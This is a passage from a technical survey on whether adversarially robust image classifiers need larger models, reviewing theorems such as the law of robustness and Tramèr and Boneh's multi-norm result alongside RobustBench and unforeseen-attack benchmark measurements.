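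A classifier might have to tell from a photograph whether an employee works the day or night shift. If day workers wear blue badges and night workers wear red ones, a tiny model can be accurate on unaltered photographs. But if an attacker can repaint the badge and not alter the face, the classifier has to recognise the person. With a million employees whose shifts follow no pattern, a classifier that is right 99% of the time under attack needs a model of more than 900,000 bits. This bound involves no cryptography and holds even for a learner with unlimited time.

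The training data would also need to include nearly every employee, so data would be a constraint as well as storage, as in Prach and Lampert's task. Still, the example suggests that asking whether natural tasks contain keys is less useful than asking how often a classifier limited to features an attacker cannot change must store many more unrelated facts than one that faces no attacker.

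## Do larger trained classifiers resist attacks better?

On standard image benchmarks, larger networks usually resist attacks better than smaller ones trained the same way. One would expect this from the cryptographic theorems, but also from several theorems that involve no cryptography.

### Fitting noisy data smoothly

A network normally needs about n parameters to fit n training points. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that it needs about nd parameters to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions in the data.

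They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance moved. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 on one class and −1 on the other, and takes the sign as its label. An attacker then has to move an input at least 1/L to bring the output to zero, so a small L guarantees robustness. The theorem concerns families of functions with p parameters. Any function in the family that fits the data better than the noise level has

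L ≥ about √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes that labels are partly random, so a function that fits them better than the noise level must have memorised some of the random noise in its training data. Without noise, the family might contain a small, smooth and perfect classifier, in which case no lower bound could hold.

The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. Finally, the theorem limits how large the parameters can be. Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound does not hold for three-layer networks with unrestricted weights, much as the cryptographic bounds do not hold when a single number can have unlimited precision.

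The core of the proof is counting how many functions a family needs before one is likely to fit n random inputs with random labels of +1 and −1. If a function with Lipschitz constant L is fixed before the data are drawn, then by isoperimetry there is at least one of the two labels that it comes close to on only a tiny fraction of inputs, about e^(−d/L²). Its chance of fitting all n points is therefore about e^(−nd/L²), so the family needs about e^(nd/L²) functions. With n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and L = 5, and ignoring constants, that is e^400,000 functions.

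Garg and colleagues use the same kind of count for model size, so by their measure the model needs about 580,000 bits. They describe their theorem as extending Bubeck and Sellke's result to learners with limited computing time. Bubeck and Sellke's result needs no such limit. It is a storage argument in which the incompressible information is label noise instead of a cryptographic key.

The bound is nearly the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store every training point with its label. A function that places a smooth bump at each stored point then fits the data with a constant L.

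Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law that don't assume isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, data points that depend on one another. The second paper also states its constants. If the noise level is 0.02 and the conclusion may fail with probability 1%, the theorem needs at least 76 million examples, far more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

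Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared their formula with experiments, though they called the comparison highly speculative. They guessed that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, so the formula requires one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The formula matches these results better than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but the network that reached 90% was smaller than the formula's minimum. For ImageNet, with 14 million photographs, they predicted that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks engineers had trained for robustness had at most about one billion.

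The comparison also mixes two quantities. L measures how steep the classifier is at its steepest point, which an attacker starting from real inputs may never reach, while the experiments counted errors on attacked test images. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two an open problem.

### Tasks whose robust classifiers are complex

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) studied classifiers without considering how a learner might find them. In his first task, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. With 100,000 coordinates, their sum favours the correct label by about 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 316, so a classifier that uses the sum is almost always right. But an attacker who can move every coordinate by 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier is vulnerable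 to this attack. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely.

The robust classifier in this task is more complex only because it is not linear. It stores no more than the vulnerable one does, so the example does not support a limit on model size.

In one version of Nakkiran's second task, a robust classifier needs a lot of storage. Like one of the tasks by Degwekar and colleagues, the task uses a function g that is hard to compute. The input contains a random n-bit string z and a slight trace of its label, g(z), which the attacker can erase. Nakkiran measures complexity by running time, which is exponential for any robust classifier. But if g is a random function, storage is also an obstacle. With 40-bit strings, g is a table of 2^40 unrelated bits, or 137 gigabytes. He thinks such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that the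 same construction would work with any function that is too hard for networks of a given size.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that even for data that look much easier, some tasks need a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to classify robustly. The two classes are well separated, so a robust classifier exists, and a flat boundary divides them, so an efficient learner can find a classifier that is accurate on unaltered inputs.

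The construction places one data point near each position in a grid. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other. An attacker can set that coordinate to exactly 1/2, which leaves the classifier only the grid position to go on, and the labels of different positions can be unrelated. With 11 dimensions and ten values for each of the first ten coordinates, the grid has ten billion positions. A family of networks that is robust on 90% of the grid, whatever the labels, must have a VC dimension of at least 500 million.

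Converting this into a minimum number of parameters gives a much weaker bound. The guaranteed minimum is only about the sixth root of the number of grid positions, which here is 46 parameters, ignoring constants. In 784 dimensions, the same formula gives about 10^130 parameters. No computer could hold a network that large, yet much smaller ones classify MNIST digits fairly robustly, so the digits cannot resemble this worst case.

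Li and colleagues offer one reason why larger trained classifiers might not resist attacks better. If the data lie on a curved surface with only k dimensions, the size required for robustness on new data grows exponentially with k, and they cite an estimate of k at about ten for MNIST. They also prove that about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for robustness on N training points of dimension d. They conjecture that trained networks have poor robustness on new images because of their limited size, not because of poor training methods.

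As in Prach and Lampert's task, a learner would run short of data as well as storage, because it would have to see most of the grid positions.

| | What makes the robust model large | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Noise in the training labels | Isoperimetry and noisy labels |
| Nakkiran, second task | A function that is hard to compute | The label leaves a fragile trace in the input |
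| Li and colleagues | Unrelated labels across a grid | Well-separated classes with a flat boundary |
| Garg and colleagues | Long pseudorandom strings | Inputs contain masked codewords |

### The first measurements

Experiments had linked size to robustness before any of these theorems appeared. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Their attack, projected gradient descent, uses the network's weights to compute which way to change each pixel, makes a small change, and repeats. The attacker may change every pixel by up to the budget.

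On MNIST, the budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Mądry and colleagues began with a network of 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in its third, and repeatedly doubled each number. The smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but when trained against the attack, they gave every image the same label. A larger network, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, correctly labelled 89.3% of digits under the strongest attack.

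On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. A network ten times wider than the original design classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness needs much more capacity than ordinary accuracy does.

They also reported that size helps even without adversarial training, at least against simple one-step attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that networks with more filters resisted gradient-based attacks better, but did no better against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem to find a change to the input that fools the network. A fair comparison of network sizes therefore needs a strong attack.

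### Changing the size and keeping the data

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests most networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a better attack. Two of the papers it lists trained CIFAR-10 networks of several sizes, and each paper used the same amount of synthetic data for every size. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used 1 million images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million. The budget is again 8 out of 255. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of test images still labelled correctly under attack, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

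| Network | Parameters (approximate) | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66% (83.53%) | 58.50% (87.35%) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 60.73% (87.33%) | 63.38% (87.50%) |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% (88.54%) | 66.10% (88.74%) |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 410 million | 64.58% (88.50%) | – |

With 100 million synthetic images, making the network 24 times larger added 7.6 percentage points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy. This is the clearest sign in these results that size helps robustness more than ordinary accuracy. But the gains shrink quickly, and going from 267 to 410 million parameters added less than half a point.

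The larger networks also used more computing time, because each training image costs more to process in a larger network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took this into account. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the error under attack. With N parameters and D images of perfect quality, the formula is

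error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where the other letters are constants. The "error" is a training loss that combines performance on attacked and unaltered images, and E is the part that neither size nor data can remove.

For a fixed amount of computing, a larger network has to train on fewer images. Under the formula, network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times as much computing calls for a network about 3 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network.

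Network size and training data can also partly replace each other. The formula predicts that halving the best network size raises the compute needed by only about 10% if the smaller network trains longer on more images.

With more computing, a larger network reached 73.71%, which was still the highest AutoAttack-based score in RobustBench's main ranking in April 2026. The second-place entry adds to that network an operation, introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), that removes small variations in the network's internal features. The operation appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack designed for it reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

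### A ceiling that size cannot remove

The formula by Bartoldson and colleagues levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited parameters and perfect data. Three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. If people would correctly label all the images the network got right, average human accuracy would also be about 90%.

They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. The attack had made the object unrecognisable in some and turned others into clear pictures of something else. The scoring still counts the original label as correct, so part of the apparent failure comes from the choice of metric and budget, as with the toy strings at a budget of 5. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

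This was a small study, and its participants knew the project well. The network still trailed people by about 17 points on valid images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the gap by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

### Better training at the same size

Better training has made small networks much more robust on RobustBench, so the earlier ones were not already as robust as their size allowed. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. By 2022, another network with the same architecture and about 46 million parameters had reached 58.04% without additional training images. That 14-point gain is nearly twice the gain from making a network 24 times larger in the table above.

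Training data also matter. WideResNet-28-10, with about 37 million parameters, scored 60.73% in 2021 with 1 million synthetic images and 67.73% in 2024 with 20 million from a newer training method. The 2024 score is higher than that of the 410-million-parameter network from 2021.

Architecture affects robustness separately from size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found that small design changes, such as using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that first cuts an image into patches, significantly increased robustness. The improved design was the most robust at several network sizes.

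Ordinary training may also miss robust classifiers that a network is large enough to represent. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network trained only on unaltered data first learns simple features that are easy to fit, and ignores more complex features that would still work under attack. It proves that if a dataset becomes harder to fit once an attacker has altered it, the trained network may be unreliable under attack.

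The 2018 and 2021 scores were therefore well below the limit for networks of their size and cannot be used to measure that limit, though this evidence does not show that a 37-million-parameter network could reach 90%.

### Pruning and distillation

Engineers can also use a large trained network to produce a small one, either by deleting most of its weights (pruning) or by training a small network to imitate it (distillation). If the small network is more robust than one of the same size trained directly, then direct training failed to find the most robust classifier possible at that size.

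RobustBench includes two pruned networks for CIFAR-10. HYDRA, a pruned WideResNet-28-10 from 2020, scores 57.14%. Unpruned networks from 2019 and 2020 with the same architecture and extra training data score between 54.92% and 62.76%, so pruning did not eliminate robustness. A pruned ResNet-18 from 2021 scores 40.41%, while three unpruned versions from the following year score between 51.06% and 55.54%, the highest trained with 10 million synthetic images. The leaderboard doesn't list how many weights were removed or the scores before pruning, so these entries are weak evidence about how small a robust network can be.

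Counting the remaining weights also understates a pruned model's size, because the model must record which weights remain. For example, a pruned network that keeps 10% of 37 million weights at 16 bits each would need 7.4 megabytes for the weights and at least another 2.2 megabytes for their positions.

Bubeck and Sellke argue that distillation cannot get around their bound, because their theorem covers every function in the small family, however the learner finds it. Starting from a large network improves the trade-off by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that network's size. A cryptographic limit would also apply to distillation. If training a large network and distilling it are both efficient, the two steps together are an efficient learning method, so they could not produce a small robust model in the masked-codeword task either. Successful distillation would therefore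 show that a network was not at its size limit, but not whether the limit had a geometric or a cryptographic cause.

Synthetic images help in a similar way, because a classifier trained on them picks up what the generative model learned. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one classifier entirely on synthetic images, and it reached 71.7%, again above the earlier record.

### Which cause do the measurements support?

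A correlation between size and robustness fits every theory in this section, so the pattern of the results matters more than their direction.

In the cryptographic tasks, a model below the size limit fails almost completely, while the CIFAR-10 scores rise gradually with size. This is evidence against a single hidden key that decides every label. It does not rule out a mixture in which a few images require a large secret and the rest do not, but the measurements here can be explained without one. The MNIST networks improved suddenly, but the smallest ones also lost their accuracy on unaltered digits during adversarial training. That looks like a failure to train under attack, unlike the cryptographic tasks, where an efficient learner can keep full ordinary accuracy with a small model.

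Bubeck and Sellke's geometric explanation has some support. If memorising noise harms robustness, stopping training before the network fits the noise should help, and they report that experiments have confirmed this. But their bound does not explain why larger networks were more robust in the scaling study. Bartoldson and colleagues showed each synthetic image to a network only once, with rare exceptions, so the networks had little chance to memorise the noise in individual labels.

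The measurements therefore don't favor either explanation. They show that training methods and data account for much of the difference between networks, and that robustness often improves with size for reasons no theorem yet explains. Varying the amount of label noise while keeping the images and the attack the same could separate the two explanations, because Bubeck and Sellke's bound applies only when there is noise to fit, whereas the cryptographic tasks require large models even when every label is correct.

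## Do trained classifiers fail against kinds of attack they were not trained on?

The unknown-metric result of Döttling and colleagues matters in practice only if a defence built for one metric tends to fail in another. Experiments on image classifiers show that this often happens, but they also point to causes other than a lack of storage.

Most of these experiments measure a change to an image in one of three ways, called norms. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L1 is the sum of the changes to all pixels. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), gives an L∞ of 0.1, an L2 of 1 and an L1 of 10. Turning ten pixels from black to white has the same L1, but its L2 is about 3.2 and its L∞ is 1. An attack with a small L∞ limit can therefore add faint noise everywhere but can't add even one bright dot.

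### Switching norms

Döttling and colleagues cite *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017), which tests the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues. That network was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen used an attack that keeps L1 and L2 small without limiting L∞. They prepared each altered digit on three undefended networks with the same architecture, then submitted it to the defended one. At one setting, 94.5% of the altered digits fooled the defended network. The average L1 was 34, equivalent to turning 34 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white.

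The defence was claimed to withstand only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attack's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.97, so its success does not contradict that claim, and attacks that stayed within 0.3 did poorly. Sharma and Chen argue from sample images that the 0.3 limit was the wrong test, because their altered digits looked cleaner than digits with weaker noise spread over every pixel.

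Training with a larger L∞ budget would not have solved the problem. The budget would have to be 1 to cover turning even a single pixel from black to white, but at 0.5 the attacker can already turn every pixel the same grey, which makes the task impossible for any classifier. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a budget of only 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11% even on unaltered digits, about what it would score by giving every image the same label.

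*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows how a network trained against L∞ attacks resists them. Its first layer ignores any pixel darker than a threshold. Most pixels in the digit images are black, so changing them by up to 0.3 has no effect on the network, but an attacker who can push a few pixels past the threshold can fool it. When the attacker could choose among L∞, L1 and L2 attacks for each image, the network labelled only 6.8% of digits correctly.

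The threshold also makes some tests misleading. Below it, small changes to a pixel leave the output exactly the same, so an attack that relies on the network's gradients has no direction to follow. The network then appears to resist L1 and L2 attacks until someone tries an attack that uses only its outputs.

### Training against several attacks at once

A designer who expects several kinds of attack can train against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried two methods, both of which generate an altered image for each kind of attack. One trains only on the image that fools the network most, and the other trains on all of them equally.

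Both methods helped, but neither matched networks trained for a single attack. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, a network trained only against L∞ attacks scored 71.0% against them but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1. Training against both raised the 16.4% to 61.1%. The most one could expect was 66.2%, the score of a specialised network in the harder of the two norms. On handwritten digits, a network trained against all three norms scored only about 50%, partly because it learned the threshold trick again.

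Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some tasks no classifier can resist two kinds of attack. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong coordinate usually equals the label, and d weak coordinates each have a mean shifted slightly towards it. If d = 10,000, the shift is 0.02 and each weak coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, then the sum of the weak coordinates averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

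An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse the lean of every weak coordinate but can hardly move the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong coordinate but can hardly affect the sum. Suppose the first attacker alters an input labelled +1 and the second alters an input labelled −1. In both altered inputs, the strong coordinate is usually +1 and the weak ones lean towards −1. The two inputs follow exactly the same distribution, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2.

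This failure has nothing to do with storage, and a larger model could not prevent it. In the encryption task, however, a model with all the keys can always recover the label. Poor results against two attacks at once are therefore weak evidence for a size limit, unless we also know that some classifier could resist both. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their task is much simpler than real data.

The computation in both of their methods grows in proportion to the number of attack types used in training. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes a method that needs less computation because it samples from the attacks instead of using all of them at every step. The paper describes the failure to transfer to other attacks as overfitting to the attack used in training.

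### Norms that cover other norms

L1, L2 and L∞ belong to a family of norms, Lp, with one for every p from 1 upwards. A linear classifier that is robust under both L1 and L∞ is also somewhat robust under the infinitely many norms between them.

Such a classifier computes a score, the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and uses its sign as the label. Let wᵢ be the weights and m the distance of the score from zero. An attacker with an L1 budget of ε₁ can move the score by at most ε₁ times the largest |wᵢ|. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε∞ can move it by at most ε∞ times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. If both amounts are below m, then

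Σwᵢ² ≤ (largest |wᵢ|) × Σ|wᵢ| < m²/(ε₁ε∞).

An L2 attacker can move the score by at most the budget times √(Σwᵢ²), so the L1 and L∞ guarantees together make any L2 budget up to √(ε₁ε∞) safe. This limit is about 1.7 with Tramèr and Boneh's budgets for digits, which are 10 for L1 and 0.3 for L∞. The L∞ guarantee alone would cover L2 changes only up to 0.3, and the L1 guarantee alone up to 0.36.

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so the same reasoning applies wherever one linear piece extends far enough around an input. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) presents a training method for such networks that gives robustness guarantees for all lp norms with p ≥ 1 at once. On four datasets, the method produced the first networks with useful guarantees in L1, L2 and L∞ together. The paper also found that earlier guarantees for one norm did not carry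 over to others, so a designer has to train for the combination.

A network that resists each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them, particularly when the mix includes changes outside this family. Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who combine two kinds of change in one image, each at reduced strength. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%, and lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 83.8% to 62.6%.

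### Attacks the designer did not foresee

A designer may not know which attacks to train against. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change the designer prepared for and some others as well. A classifier may fail against such an attacker simply because nobody prepared it for those other changes. The learner in the encryption task, however, knows every metric the attacker might choose and lacks only the space to prepare for them all. The closest practical parallel to that task is therefore training against several known attacks.

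Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured such failures on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks, and scored defences on six attacks that include warping, artificial fog and artificial snow. A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained on that attack. For networks trained against L∞ attacks, a larger training budget eventually made the unforeseen-attack score worse:

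| L∞ training budget (out of 255) | Score against L∞ | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Someone who tested these networks only against L∞ attacks would have preferred a budget of 16 to one of 4, although a budget of 4 protects better against the other attacks. Training against L2 worked better and reached an average of 50.7. Training against both L2 and L∞ took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

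In an October 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and used eight of them as the main test. Each attack adjusts the settings of a visual effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the pattern of wood-grain rings laid over the photograph, to cause as many errors as possible. They checked with human participants that the altered photographs kept their meaning. The table gives accuracy under attack on the full ImageNet task, with an L∞ budget of 4 out of 255:

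| Network | L∞ | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ | 38.9% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 | 34.1% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, trained against L∞ | 57.1% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attack training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
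| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attack training | 15.3% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

The JPEG attack alters an image in the compressed form used by JPEG files, and Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over it. The ConvNeXt network fails completely against L∞ attacks, which use the norm that researchers test most, but it does better on average than either of the defended ResNets. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, has the best average although it was not trained against any attack, but it still mislabels nearly three quarters of the attacked photographs.

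*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ran a broader test of 16 defended networks, using nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 2,880 evaluations in all. The defences did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case every one did worse than random guessing. The worst-case score depends heavily on the strongest attack in the collection, so it does not show that the defences are useless. It is still the relevant score against an attacker who can choose the attack after seeing the network.

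### One metric for many attacks

Another approach is to find a metric that matches human perception and train against attacks that are small under it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features. The paper presents the changes that LPIPS counts as small as a close approximation to the set of all changes that people fail to notice. If the match were exact, the designer would know which metric to use, at least for imperceptible attacks.

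Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes. Its average accuracy against their eight attacks was 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained in an ordinary norm. Adding a penalty for unstable high-level features, proposed in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, raised the method's average to 29.5%. Both gains are real but small. The test was harder than the one the metric was designed for, because people can easily see snow or coloured polygons on a photograph while still recognising the object.

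### How image metrics differ from those in the theorem

In the encryption task, the number of possible metrics matters only because the classifier needs many separate secrets to handle them all, and a key for one feature does not help it read another.

Image metrics overlap much more. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by 3/255 gives an L2 distance of about 4.6. The L2-trained ResNet-50 in the table had an L2 budget of 5, so its training covered every L∞ change of up to 3/255. This helps explain why it scored 34.1% against L∞ attacks, close to the 38.9% scored by the network trained against them.

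Training against one attack helps against some other attacks much more than others. The same L2 training raised accuracy against the JPEG attack from zero to 39.7%, but left accuracy against Kaleidoscope at 0.3%. Training against one attack can also protect against a second better than training against the second protects against the first. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained against L1 scored 53.1% when the attacker could use either L1 or L∞, compared with 16.4% for the one trained against L∞. Where attacks overlap, a network can use the same features against several of them, so the size needed to resist them all should grow more slowly than in the theorem. For attacks as different as Kaleidoscope and L2 noise, the network may need more nearly separate features, as in the theorem.

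### Does covering more metrics need a larger model?

The theorem suggests a pattern to look for in trained networks. A network of a given size would resist any one of several attacks when trained against that attack, but would not resist all of them when trained against them together. A large enough network would resist them all.

The first two parts of this pattern appear, in a mild form, in Tramèr and Boneh's results. They used the same architecture for every CIFAR-10 network, and the networks trained to resist attacks in two norms scored about five percentage points below the best possible score. But these networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to fit that data, and their errors came on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that withstand both attacks. A larger network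 might learn such features, but so might one trained on more data, and in Tramèr and Boneh's theoretical task no such features exist.

They also describe a case in which storing more would help. When an attacker rotates a CIFAR-10 image, black pixels fill the empty corners. A classifier could contain two specialised networks, using the one trained on rotations when the corners are black and the L∞ network otherwise. This would give the best possible average performance over the two attacks but require storing both networks, much as a model must store more keys to do better on the encryption task. Training a single network against both attacks did not produce an equally good solution. But combining specialists does not work in general, because an attacker may be able to make the classifier choose the wrong network.

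Size does seem to help against unforeseen attacks in some families of networks. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two generations of the ConvNeXt design, none of them trained against attacks:

| Parameters | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 10.6% | 19.1% |

For version 2, a network seven times larger was almost twice as accurate under attack, while its ordinary accuracy rose only from 83.0% to 85.8%. But an even larger version 2 network scored 17.7%. The change in training and design between versions also mattered about as much as size. Kang and colleagues found almost no effect of size in older networks with ordinary training. On their six attacks, the tiny SqueezeNet scored 12.8 and the far larger ResNeXt-101 scored 13.4.

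Better training also helps without adding parameters. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training with PixMix, which blends other patterns into the training images, and raised average accuracy on the eight attacks from 41.4% to 47.4%. They report a larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for the noise-generating method from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*. That gain probably overstates the method's benefit, since a network with the same architecture trained only against L2 scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper.

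None of these comparisons isolates the effect in the theorem. Tramèr and Boneh varied the number of attacks on a fixed architecture, and the ConvNeXt comparison used the same attacks on networks of different sizes. Dai and colleagues analyse architecture size among other factors, and warn that trends seen with a single known attack do not always hold for several. A direct test would train networks of many sizes against one, two, four and eight kinds of attack, and record how large a network must be to reach a given accuracy against each set. If the required size rose steeply for attacks that share few features and hardly at all for attacks that overlap, limited storage would be a plausible explanation. If accuracy instead levelled off at the same point for every size, a conflict between the attacks, as in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, or a shortage of data would be a more likely explanation.
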